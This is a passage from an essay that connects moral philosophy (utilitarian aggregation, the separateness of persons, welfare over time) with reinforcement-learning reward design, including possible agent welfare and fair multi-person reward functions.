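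Roff's comparison works better for time. An agent that avoids the goal to collect small rewards prefers many slightly good steps to a few very good ones because it maximises a total. The usual fix, a penalty for every step, is a critical level for moments, and it can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent can touch lava, which ends the episode at once with a reward of −10, or continue for 20 steps with a reward of 1 each. If its designer subtracts 2 from every reward, the returns are −12 and −20, so the agent chooses the lava.

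But the designer has remedies that the moral philosopher lacks. She can make the penalty for touching lava −100 and leave the other rewards alone, but nobody may change a person's welfare level because the total came out badly. Discounting can also help. With γ at 0.8, a stream of rewards of 1 is worth at most 5 however long it lasts, so it never exceeds the 9.76 that three steps at 4 are worth. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 100, and the agent would choose the twenty steps.

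The number of steps is also partly up to the designer. A robot that acts ten times a second gets ten times as many rewards as one that acts once a second, and its designer can divide each reward by ten to keep the total the same. The number of people in a welfare sum doesn't depend on how finely time is divided.

Even if each reward were a moment of pleasure, a longer episode would add moments to one subject's experience. Parfit considered a case of this kind, a choice between a century of ecstasy and an eternity that is always barely worth living. Whichever is better is better for the person who would live it, and she could compare the two from her own point of view. Enlarging a population adds new subjects, each with their own point of view, who would miss nothing if they never existed. The total view and its rivals disagree mainly about whether the welfare of such people is a reason to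 create them. That question does not arise when one agent's episode runs for seventeen more steps.

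## Sacrifice within a life and between lives

If Ana works late on Monday so that she can enjoy Friday, she may lose 2 units of welfare on Monday and gain 5 on Friday. Her week is better by 3, and most people would call the exchange sensible. If Ana loses 2 so that Ben can gain 5, the total is also better by 3, and a utilitarian approves for the same reason. But in the second exchange Ana doesn't get the 5. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued about whether accepting the first exchange is a reason to accept the second.

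### Sidgwick's question

People usually ask for a justification of sacrifice between lives but not of sacrifice within a life. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, thought that both needed one. If a utilitarian has to explain why I should give up some of my happiness for another person's greater happiness, an egoist should have to explain why I should give up "a present pleasure for a greater one in the future", and why I should care more about my own future feelings than about other people's. Sidgwick thought this was especially hard to explain for followers of David Hume, who held that there is no permanent self, only a series of feelings. On that view, it is unclear why one part of the series should care more about another part of the same series than about a different series.

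Given this question, the prudent egoist needs to defend giving full weight to every moment of one life and none to any other life. The question does not support utilitarianism by itself, because egoism lies between two alternatives. Someone could respond by caring about everybody's future, or by caring about nobody's, including their own, like an agent with a discount factor of 0.

Sidgwick supplied one himself. He wrote that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that a person is concerned with the quality of her own existence in a way that she is not concerned with anyone else's. He could not see how to prove that this distinction should make no difference to what a person ultimately aims at. If an egoist claims that her happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick could reply that Ben's equal happiness is just as important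 from that point of view. But an egoist who claims only that she ought to pursue her own happiness can ignore this argument.

Sidgwick therefore accepted two axioms: prudence, which is implied in egoism, and rational benevolence, on which utilitarianism rests. He did not infer benevolence from prudence, and he believed that morality would not be completely rational until somebody showed that the two never conflict.

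### Rawls and Nozick

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition 1999, first published 1971), Rawls thought that many people extend to society the way we reason about a single life. We each balance our own losses against our own gains, and our welfare seems to consist of our satisfactions at different moments. It then seems natural that a society's welfare consists of its members' satisfactions, and that a society may balance one member's loss against another's gain. To do this, the utilitarian imagines an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were her own and arranges them into a single system. Rawls objected that this merges many people into one, and that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons."

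Rawls worried mainly about distribution. A person who wants the greatest total satisfaction does not mind whether it comes on Monday or Friday. If a society follows the same rule, it will consider whether satisfaction goes to Ana or Ben only to break ties, and a large enough gain for many people could justify taking away the liberty of a few. Utilitarians answer that secure liberties nearly always lead to a greater total. Rawls replied that this makes liberty depend on how the facts turn out. He also objected that if people enjoy discriminating against others, a utilitarian has to count their enjoyment as a benefit.

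This diagnosis applies to one argument for utilitarianism, which Rawls called the most natural but not the only one. It does not fit Sidgwick, who gave benevolence a separate axiom. It fits Harsanyi better, because although his theorem has no spectator, it requires the overall ranking to obey the same four axioms as one person's ranking. Rawls held that the right principle for a thing depends on its nature, and that a society is made up of distinct people with separate ends. Someone who agrees can ask, as Diamond did with his coin toss, why a society's ranking should have the same structure as a person's.

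Nozick reached a more extreme conclusion in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He began with sacrifices within a life, such as going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, and asked why some people should not similarly bear losses for the overall social good. He answered that there is no social entity that bears the loss and then enjoys the benefit. There are only different people, and the one who loses "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Nozick concluded that no gain to others justifies sacrificing a person, so morality limits what we may do to people, whatever total would result.

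The dentist's patient suits Nozick's argument because she both gets the benefit and chose the treatment. If Ben drags Ana to the dentist, she has a complaint even though she benefits. Nozick recognised this kind of case, since he said that a ban on forcing people for their own good would need further argument. If Ana freely gives Ben a kidney, nobody has wronged her, though she may get nothing back. This suggests that an uncompensated loss is objectionable mainly when somebody else imposes it.

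### Replies to the two critics

Utilitarians point out that Ben has only one life too. If we refuse to take 2 from Ana, Ben goes without 5, and he gets no overbalancing good in return either. An essay in *Reading Nozick* (1981) adds that we can make sense of compensation between people without supposing that a social entity exists. We need only believe, as most people do, that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one person to.

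Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer observe that anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help people in need already accepts imposing a cost on one person for another's benefit. This is a good reply to Rawls, whose own principles can require the wealthy to give things up without compensation. It would not persuade Nozick, who opposed such taxes. He could say that taking from Ana is worse than failing to help Ben, even if the amounts are the same. That may be right, but his objection would then depend on a distinction between harming and not helping, which does not obviously follow from the separateness of persons.

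Hare openly accepted the comparison with prudence. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that equal concern for people means treating others' interests "in the same way as a prudent person treats his own interests". He denied that this ignores the separateness of persons. But a prudent person who puts up with a bad Monday will be there to enjoy Friday, whereas Ana will not experience what Ben gains from her sacrifice. Hare needs a reason to think this difference does not matter, and giving equal weight to Ana and Ben does not provide one.

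In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that a person's existence consists of nothing more than a body, a brain and a series of connected thoughts and experiences. The connections include memories, intentions and character traits, and they weaken with time. A person at seventy may have few of these connections to herself at ten. If only such connections hold a life together, it matters less than we thought whether a loss and the gain that makes up for it belong to the same life.

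Parfit saw that this could lead to either of two conclusions. Suppose Ana loses 20 in childhood by going to a strict school and gains 25 in old age as a result. If the boundaries between people are less important than they seemed, the exchange is worth making, and so is one in which Ana loses 20 and Ben gains 25. But we might instead decide that the child and the old woman are a little like two people, and that it is unfair to burden one for the other's benefit. Parfit's view weakens the contrast that Rawls and Nozick relied on, but it doesn't settle whether we should add gains and losses both within a life and between lives, or in neither case.

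Other replies accept the contrast and deny that it counts against adding. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, goes through several interpretations of separateness and argues that none of them is a reason to reject aggregation, which is the combining of different people's gains and losses into one judgment. In one of his examples, the value of an outcome for two people is

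½(w₁ + w₂) − ¼|w₁ − w₂|,

which is their average welfare minus a quarter of the gap between them. Levels of 8 and 3 yield 5.5 − 1.25 = 4.25, and levels of 5 and 5 yield 5, so this rule prefers the equal outcome even though its total is lower. It amounts to giving three quarters of the weight to whoever is worse off and one quarter to the other. Brink (1993), in *The separateness of persons, distributive norms, and moral theory*, similarly defends a version of utilitarianism that gives priority to the worse off. Rules of this kind meet Rawls's complaint about distribution, but they still allow a large enough gain for Ben to outweigh a loss for Ana, so Nozick would reject them too.

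Hirose also considers people who do not know who they are, like the observer in Harsanyi's second argument. Such a person would accept losing 2 as Ana to gain 5 as Ben. This reasoning appeals to each person's point of view and not to the good of society, but it still does not compensate the real Ana, who never had a chance of being Ben and gets nothing in return for her loss.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Receptacles* (2015) responds to the suspicion that utilitarians see people as mere containers for welfare. If a doctor had enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people, it would be a moral mistake for her to feel as indifferent as someone choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks utilitarians can explain the mistake by treating each person's happiness as a separate good. The doctor should then feel torn, and regret the death for the sake of the person who died.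 An art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others can similarly regret losing that painting. This seems right about what utilitarians can feel, but it doesn't change what they should do, which still depends on total welfare.

### Jones in the transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. We can spare him an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match that many people are enjoying. Most readers think we should help Jones, however many people are watching.

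To compare how the various rules apply to Jones, suppose his welfare level is 1 if he stays in pain and 100 if we help him, and each viewer's is 101 with the match and 100 without it. The last column gives the audience size at which the two options are equally good.

| Rule | Jones's gain from help | Each viewer's loss | Audience at which they balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 99 | 1 | 99 |
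| Sum of square roots | 9 | about 0.05 | about 180 |
| Sum of −1 divided by welfare | 0.99 | about 0.0001 | 9,999 |
| Maximin | The worst-off level rises from 1 to 100 | Ignored | None |

Parfit thought that we favour Jones because he is so much worse off than the viewers, and the middle rows give him priority for that reason. With more priority, it takes more viewers to outweigh his pain, but as long as the weights are finite, some number of viewers is enough. Chappell's utilitarian would also leave him in pain, but with regret. Utilitarians may reply that we cannot really imagine large numbers, and that our intuitions about a million viewers and a billion are much the same. This gives us less reason to trust the intuition that we should help Jones, but it does not show that the intuition is false.

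Maximin always helps Jones, but it would also have us give a sweet to the most miserable person alive instead of preventing a war that leaves that person untouched. Scanlon proposed comparing people's complaints individually. Jones has a much stronger complaint than any one football fan, so we help him. Applied strictly, this method runs into difficulty when the smaller benefits are also important, because it would give one adult fifty more years of life rather than give a million children with cancer five more years each. Scanlon allowed numbers to count when the lesser harms are serious enough to be relevant to the greater one, which would help the children without helping the football fans. This requires deciding how serious a harm must be to count as relevant.

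Parfit argued against such limits by showing that everyone can end up worse off if we always give one person a year of life rather than give any number of others one minute each, even though giving the year may seem better. Imagine a community of 1,051,201 people that faces this choice once for every member. If it always gives the year, each person gains one year. If it always gives everyone else the minute, each person gains 1,051,200 minutes, which is two years.

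The calculation is correct, but it may not settle the single choice. When the community repeats the choice for every member, each person gives up a year and gets two years back in minutes. Rawls and Nozick had no objection to such exchanges within a life. In a single choice, one person loses a year and never gets it back. Parfit's supporters reply that a million minutes do as much good when the community hands them out once as when it does so repeatedly, but the critics deny that the total good decides the matter.

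Suppose the trade in Jones's case occurs within one life, and somebody offers Jones an hour of severe pain in return for years of football matches that he would otherwise miss. He might well accept, and nobody would think him wronged. So the objection to the original case cannot be that severe pain always matters more than any number of small pleasures. The one-life case is also a problem for Parfit's explanation. If priority goes to whoever is badly off at a given moment, it should count against this trade as well. If it goes to people whose whole lives are bad, one painful hour need not put Jones among them. The critics have a simpler explanation of the difference between the cases, which is that Jones himself receives the benefit in the one-life case.

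### Is a life the sum of its moments?

The argument that Rawls criticised assumes that a prudent person adds up her welfare across moments. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) give the best-known modern defence of that idea, drawing on psychology and economics. They call the pleasure or pain of a single moment "instant utility" and conclude that the value of a whole experience is the sum (strictly, the integral) of instant utility over time.

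The argument needs a neutral point, at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman and colleagues compare it to temperature. If you put your hands in two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands will eventually feel neither hot nor cold. The argument also needs two axioms: separability between moments, and time neutrality, which gives every moment the same weight.

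These conditions lead to a sum because duration can serve as the unit. Suppose one minute of pain at level 7 is exactly as bad as two minutes at level 6. If an episode has one minute at level 7 followed by three at level 6, separability allows us to replace the first minute with two at level 6, making five minutes at level 6. We can convert any other episode into minutes at level 6 in the same way, and the number of minutes is its total. This theorem therefore gets its scale from trade-offs between lengths of time, whereas Harsanyi's used trade-offs between probabilities.

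The philosopher David Velleman had already attacked both axioms in *Well-Being and Time* (1991). A life whose stages have levels of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has the same total as a life that goes through those levels in reverse, but most people would rather have the one that improves. Velleman's explanation was that later years can change what earlier ones were worth to the person, although they cannot change how the earlier ones felt. He did not think the preference arose because later years count for more. He compared two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by contentment. One divorces, is happy with somebody else, and regards the first ten years as wasted. The other works through the trouble, and those years become the foundation of a happy marriage.

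A defender of addition can say that looking back with satisfaction is pleasant, so the later moments already include its value. But Velleman could stipulate that the moments of the two lives are equally pleasant and still prefer one life. If welfare is only a matter of how experience feels, he would be wrong, because a life's story could not add to it. Separability looks doubtful, however, if what happens to a person also matters. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev 2023) raises philosophical problems for the same two axioms. *Back to Kahneman* calls the additive view "personal utilitarianism" and argues that it may be hard to find slices of life that we can measure separately.

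If prudence is not simply a matter of adding up welfare over time, then extending it to society does not yield utilitarianism, and the argument Rawls described fails in its premise about a single life. This does not refute utilitarianism, which needs only a welfare value for each whole life. Someone can therefore agree with Velleman about welfare within a life and with Sidgwick about benevolence.

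### Sixty seconds in cold water

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and Redelmeier, 1993) reports a famous experiment that seems to show that people do not add up the pain of each moment when they compare experiences. Thirty-two volunteers went through two unpleasant trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature slowly rose to 15°C, which most of them still found painful, but less so. Half of the volunteers did the short trial first. The researchers then told the volunteers that there would be a third trial and let them choose which one to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 (69 per cent) chose the long trial.

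Kahneman and colleagues explain such choices with the peak-end rule, according to which people remember an episode by averaging the pain of its worst and last moments. Ten minutes of pain at level 8 total 80, with a peak-end average of 8. Adding five minutes at level 4 raises the total to 100 but lowers the peak-end average to 6, so people would remember the longer episode as less painful.

Other studies they report fit the rule. Patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, a bowel examination, and later rated the whole procedure. The later rating correlated at 0.67 with the peak-end average and at only 0.03 with the procedure's length, although the length varied a good deal around its average of 23 minutes. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute with half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but those patients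 remembered the procedure as less bad.

These findings show that people's choices are a poor guide to how much pain they will feel. Kahneman and colleagues give an extreme example, a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Every morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters, even though the shocks harm him.

But the experiment cannot show that welfare is the sum of instant utility. We can call the long trial the wrong choice by assuming only that adding pain to an experience makes it no better. Maximin for moments satisfies this principle, and so do many other rules that do not sum utility. The choice of the long trial cannot refute the sum either, since the volunteers may have made a mistake. That seems likely, because people agree that duration matters when it is pointed out to them. A follower of Velleman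 could say that a better ending made the long trial better, but it is hard to see how half a minute of cold water resolves a story. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where a separate value judgment has made the quality of experience the relevant standard.

### Losses in a learning agent

A dental patient accepts drilling now for a healthy tooth later, which makes sense because the same person experiences both. A learning agent makes a similar exchange whenever it accepts a low reward now for higher ones later, but the learning algorithm does not require a single subject who experiences both.

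Q-learning learns from records of single steps, each of which contains a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation. These records can come from different machines. If one robot takes the first step and gets −2, another takes the second and gets 0, and a third takes the last and gets 5, and the three share a table of estimated values, the table will eventually list the first action's value as 3, although no robot has gone through the whole sequence. That value correctly predicts the total reward a robot would get by doing so. But if the robots could feel their rewards, the one that lost 2 would have received nothing in return.

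Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, argues that programs like these already deserve a very small amount of moral consideration. He holds that sentience (the capacity to feel) has no sharp boundary, and that a mind has more of it the more mental operations of certain kinds it performs. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of some operations in animal brains that are closely connected with an animal's welfare. He adds that those who think sentience is all or nothing should at least give some probability to the programs having it.

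The similarity to brains is clearest in the prediction error, the difference between what an agent gets and what it expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

V(s) is the return the agent expected in its old situation, and V(s′) is the return it expects in its new one. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave much like δ. But Tomasik warns that this signal relates to learning, which is not the same as liking or wanting. After training, an animal's dopamine rises when a cue signals food, but the main pleasure comes from eating the food. He therefore suspects that pleasure corresponds to the reward r.

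Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define happiness as δ instead, partly because people's reported happiness seems to depend on how results compare with expectations. If we add up the δs of an episode, with the same discounting as the rewards and with V held fixed, each V(s′) cancels the V(s) of the next step. This leaves G − V(s₀), the return minus what the agent expected at the start. An agent that expects 100 and gets 100 has a total of 0, and so does one that expects −100 and gets it. An agent with correct expectations therefore has, on average, zero total happiness, however high its return.

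The zero point of the reward scale creates another difficulty. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes a simulated box that has to balance a pole. It gets 0 when the pole is nearly upright, −1 when it tilts and −1,000 when it tips too far, and he remarks that doing this to an animal would be an outrage. But if all episodes have the same length, adding 1,000 to every reward would not change the best policy, and the box would get 1,000, 999 or 0, with no punishment. If reward were welfare, this addition would turn a life of suffering into one of pleasure. Welfare, if there is any, seems more likely to depend on how the rest of the program uses the reward.

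A more basic doubt is about consciousness. Tomasik shows how easily a program can pass a simple test for it by describing an agent that checks whether a variable called "mood" is set to "happy" and then chooses to smile. He declines to call this agent conscious to any appreciable degree. He proposes using many tests at once and treating sentience as a matter of degree. But one could also conclude that these tests do not measure sentience in programs, so passing more of them counts for little. People also learn a good deal without being aware of it. Tomasik replies that the parts of the brain involved may be conscious in a crude way that we cannot report, which is possible but hard to check.

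More recent work has moved from simple learning programs to language models and agents built from them. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) lists indicators of consciousness drawn from scientific theories, including learning from feedback in pursuit of goals, but concludes that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that conscious or robustly agentic systems are a realistic possibility in the near future, and that companies should start preparing for them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) argues that some existing language agents already have wellbeing because they have beliefs and desires. None of these arguments depends on reward being a measure of welfare. Such a measure would be hard to apply to a language model after training, when it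 normally receives no reward.

If Tomasik is nevertheless right, if r measures how pleasant each step is, and if its zero is the neutral point, then an undiscounted return is the agent's total welfare, provided that Velleman's objection does not apply. It may not apply to simple minds. Velleman thought that a cow has good and bad moments but cannot care about its life as a whole, which therefore has no value for it. If so, a simple agent's moments would matter, but later ones could not compensate it for earlier ones. A discounted return would not measure total welfare in any case, because it gives later pleasures less weight.

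Adding the welfare of several agents would be a further step. Comparing welfare between two individuals is about as easy as it could be when they are exact copies of a program with the same reward rule, and Robbins's doubt about such comparisons hardly applies. But neither copy's return would include the other's welfare unless a designer had put it into the reward.

Training complicates this, because a program often learns from thousands of separate runs. Suppose an early run of the pole-balancing box ends in a reward of −1,000, and the program learns enough from it to do better in every later run. The algorithm makes the same update whether one subject lasts through all the runs or each run is a separate subject. If there is one subject, it suffers in the bad run and benefits later, as with a trip to the dentist. If each run is a separate subject, the bad run sacrifices one individual for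 the benefit of others.

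## Reward functions that contain several people's welfare

Suppose a designer wants an agent to serve several people and can measure how well each person is doing at every step. This gives one stream of rewards per person, but the agent can maximise only one number. The designer has to decide how to combine the streams, and whether to do so at each step or only at the end of the run.

### Adding in either order

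Let Ana's rewards be a₁, a₂ and so on, and Ben's b₁, b₂ and so on, all on a common scale. If the same discount factor applies to both, their returns add up to

(a₁ + γa₂ + …) + (b₁ + γb₂ + …) = (a₁ + b₁) + γ(a₂ + b₂) + …

The left side adds over time first and then over people. If each return measures a person's welfare, the result is the utilitarian total. The right side adds over people first, and it is the return of an ordinary agent whose reward at each step is a + b. In the earlier table of Ana, Ben and Chidi, with γ at 0.9, the three rows sum to 7.31, 6.43 and 2.71, and the three columns to 7, 5.4 and 4.05. Both sets total 16.45.

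Chance makes no difference, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Fixed weights make no difference either. *FairDICE* (2025) and *AETDICE* (2026) both note that maximizing a weighted sum of several people's returns reduces to an ordinary learning problem with one combined reward. This makes precise Gabriel's suggestion that reinforcement learning and utilitarianism share a structure.

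The agent also doesn't need to remember who received what. What Ana and Ben have received so far adds a fixed amount to the total, so the best action is the one that adds most to the total from now on, even if everything so far has gone to Ana.

### One item a day

Other welfare functions do not allow the same exchange. Suppose an agent gives away one item each day, and an item is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Over two days, without discounting, the agent can produce three pairs of totals.

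| Who gets the items | Ana's total | Ben's total | Sum | Minimum | Product | Each day's minimum, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana twice | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One each | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben twice | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is highest when Ana gets both items. Under maximin and Nash welfare, it is better for each person to get one, so the right choice on the second day depends on who got the first item. The second item should go to the other person.

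Rewarding the agent with each day's minimum benefit does not produce maximin. Somebody goes without every day, so the reward is always 0 and every plan scores the same. A milder rule, which rewards the agent with the sum of the square roots of the day's benefits, also fails. An item for Ana adds √3, or about 1.73, and an item for Ben adds about 1.41, so Ana gets both. Applied to the two-day totals, the same rule gives 2.45 for two items to Ana and 3.15 for one each, so it favors one each.

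*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes the daily method as treating each time step as a separate trade-off. This is appropriate when a later benefit can't make up for an earlier lack. If the item were the day's only meal, for example, two meals tomorrow would not make up for none today. When benefits can make up for one another, the designer has to apply the welfare function to each person's total over time.

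In this example, the agent could follow a fixed timetable, with Ana on the first day and Ben on the second, without remembering anything. A timetable fails once chance plays a part. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a case with n people in which one person, picked at random, receives 1. The agent then gives 1 to everybody except one person of its choice. If it leaves out the person who already has 1, everyone ends up with 1 and the Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anybody else, that person ends up with 0 and the Nash welfare is 0. An agent that remembers who received the first 1 always scores 1, while an agent that sees only its present situation has to guess, and its expected score is 1/n, or 0.1 with ten people.

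### Running totals

The fix is to record each person's running total in the situation the agent observes, and to reward the change in the minimum total. If Ana gets the first item, the totals go from (0, 0) to (3, 0). The minimum stays at 0, so the reward is 0. If Ben then gets the second, the totals become (3, 2), the minimum rises from 0 to 2, and the reward is 2. The return is therefore 2, the minimum of the final totals. If one person gets both items, the reward is 0 at both steps.

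This works for any welfare function that gives a finite number for each set of totals. The reward is the welfare of the new totals minus the welfare of the old ones. When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final welfare minus the initial welfare. Bowling and colleagues derived rewards from the utility of a history in the same way, and the running totals serve the same purpose as the stamped museum ticket. The rewards add up exactly only if the agent's own discount factor is 1. At 0.9, the reward of 2 on the second day would count as only 1.8, and in a longer task the agent might accept a lower final minimum in order to raise the minimum sooner.

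*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent has to remember to treat people fairly. In one example, two countries share 80,000 doses of vaccine. Under the first plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives 20,000 in each of the next two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, so a reward for the change in the lower of the two countries' totals gives both plans the same return. But under the first plan, people in country B wait two months for their first dose, and some may fall ill in the meantime.

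A designer who cares about the wait can reward the minimum itself every month, not just its change. In thousands of doses, the running minimum is 0, 0, 20 and 40 under the first plan, a total of 60, and 10, 20, 30 and 40 under the second, a total of 100. Alamdari and colleagues call assessment at the end long-term fairness and assessment at regular intervals periodic fairness, or anytime fairness if it happens at every step. Periodic assessment again adds over time, but each amount it adds is a judgment about how the people stand relative to one another.

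They also prove when a finite memory is enough. The measure of how people are doing must take only finitely many values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to compute it by reading the history one step at a time. Running totals in a task that never ends don't meet these conditions because they can grow without limit, though in practice most runs stop before that matters.

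A memory slows learning because the agent has to learn what to do for every possible record. The paper's algorithm, FairQCM, speeds it up. The record doesn't affect how the world responds to an action, so after each real step the algorithm can calculate what the reward would have been with a different record. For example, when the agent hands a customer a doughnut with the totals at (3, 2), it also learns about handing it over when they are (0, 5).

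In the main test, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps, and each of five customers is at the counter with a fixed probability. The reward is a logarithmic form of Nash welfare applied to the customers' running totals of doughnuts, or 0 if the agent offers the doughnut to somebody who isn't there. FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods, including a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a simulated bank, where the agent had to make a profit of 10 per cent and keep the number of loans to two groups equal. The bank is a weaker test of welfare, because a loan counts towards the group's total even if the borrower defaults and loses credit score.

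### When people discount differently

Maximizing even the utilitarian sum can require memory, because exchanging the two sums assumed that everyone had the same discount factor. Suppose Ana's is 0.5 and Ben's is 0.9, and the daily gifts continue forever. Discounted to the first day, an item is worth 3 to Ana or 2 to Ben on day one, 1.5 or 1.8 on day two, and 0.75 or 1.62 on day three. The best plan gives Ana the first item and Ben all the rest, for a total of 3 + 18 = 21.

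An agent with no memory never reaches the second part of this plan, for the same reason as in the work-and-play example from Pitis. Ana gets every item, and the total is only 6.

His proof shows why no fixed weights help. Let the overall value be a weighted sum of Ana's value and Ben's, with weights p and q. After one step, Ana's remaining value is multiplied by p × 0.5 and Ben's by q × 0.9. To rank tomorrow's plans the same way tomorrow as it does today, the agent must use these new weights tomorrow, and their ratio differs from p/q unless the discount factors are equal. Pitis therefore multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor after every step. If both weights start at 1, they are 0.5 and 0.9 on the second day. An item is then worth 1.5 for Ana and 1.8 for Ben, so the agent keeps to its plan.

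The agent is now consistent, but it soon stops being impartial. After ten days, Ana's weight is about 0.3 per cent of Ben's, although she still wants an item as much as she did on the first day. Pitis recognises this problem, which economists call a dictatorship of the first period because the preferences people had at the start determine all later decisions.

His compromise, historical discounting, mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. He tried it on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day of play, and he valued each result by the standards of the first day. With only inherited weights, the agent plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.2. With only fresh weights, it plays for five days and then every tenth day, which is worth 2.635. With 95 per cent inherited weight, it plays once, works for 23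 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.163, only slightly less than 3.2, and later preferences still have an effect.

A utilitarian of Edgeworth's kind would leave Ana's discount factor out of a sum of welfare if it describes her impatience and not how much her future pleasures will be worth when they come. Both streams would then be discounted by the same factor. Pitis mentions the possibility of an objective time preference and leaves it open. The conflict comes from respecting what people prefer today about their own futures, which not every utilitarian thinks we should do.

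### When people disagree about the facts

Different beliefs cause similar trouble. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) imagine that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

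Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9, and Bob thinks the same of green, so each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this to a guaranteed half each, which is worth 20. But a robot that maximised the sum of their utilities would always split the cake, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake only 30, whatever its colour.

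Desai and colleagues study policies that cannot be made better for one person without being made worse for the other, when each person's outcome is judged by that person's own beliefs. They prove that such a policy must evaluate each person's prospects using that person's beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has since observed. If the weights start equal and the cake looks red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. When both people have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the rule becomes the fixed weighted sum of Harsanyi's theorem.

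In one experiment, a small agent moved on a grid with two goals, one for each of its owners. The first owner believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that one in five would fail. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent headed towards the second owner's goal, then turned towards the first owner's after eight successful moves. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first owner's weight immediately fell to zero.

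The theorem describes what people would agree to in advance, but it gives little reason to think the agreement is good for them. If the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green, Alice and Bob each average 15 from their bet, when they could have had 20. Pitis similarly objects that the bargain wastes information whenever the agent knows more than its owners. Being wrong about a sensor also does not make a person's welfare less important, so a utilitarian designer would keep the weights equal.

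### Fair chances and fair results

Maximizing the minimum expected benefit is one kind of fairness that a reward function cannot express, even with memory. When the agent has one item to give on a single day, giving it to Ana with a probability of 40 per cent makes her expected benefit 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and Ben's 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The minimum of the expected benefits is then 1.2, the highest it can be, but the expected minimum is 0 because one of them always gets nothing.

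This is the same problem as Diamond's coin toss. The ex ante standard is the welfare of expected totals, and the ex post standard is the expected welfare of final totals. A reward for the change in the minimum captures the ex post standard. No reward captures the ex ante standard, because expected returns satisfy independence and so can never rank a lottery above the better of its outcomes. Running totals don't help, because they don't record what might have happened. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* finds that a single Markovian reward cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

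The two standards also disagree over two days. If the agent uses the 40 per cent lottery on both days, each person's expected total is 2.4, which is better ex ante than the certain totals of 3 and 2 from giving each person one item. But the chance that the lotteries give each person one item is 48 per cent, so the expected minimum is 0.96 instead of 2.

Researchers disagree about whether to maximise expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because the other standard can call a policy fair when it is unfair every time and fair only on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that their method cannot guarantee fairness, because welfare functions of this kind are not linear, and it maximises the welfare of expected returns instead. The two quantities differ because the functions are not linear,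 but that doesn't show which one is fair. The answer seems to depend on whether the situation is repeated. If the same two people take part in the 40 per cent lottery on a hundred days, Ana can expect about 40 items and Ben about 60, worth roughly 120 to each, and most of the unfairness of single days evens out. When there is only one kidney to give, no later round can make up for the result, and the choice between the standards is a moral one.

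A designer who prefers the ex ante standard needs a different optimisation method, and several exist. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, work with the probability that the agent will be in each situation and take each action at each step. A person's expected total is the sum of these probabilities weighted by that person's rewards. If the designer knows how the environment works, finding the best probabilities is a standard problem with efficient solution methods, and the agent's policy follows from the answer. In the one-day example, the best probability for Ana is 0.4.

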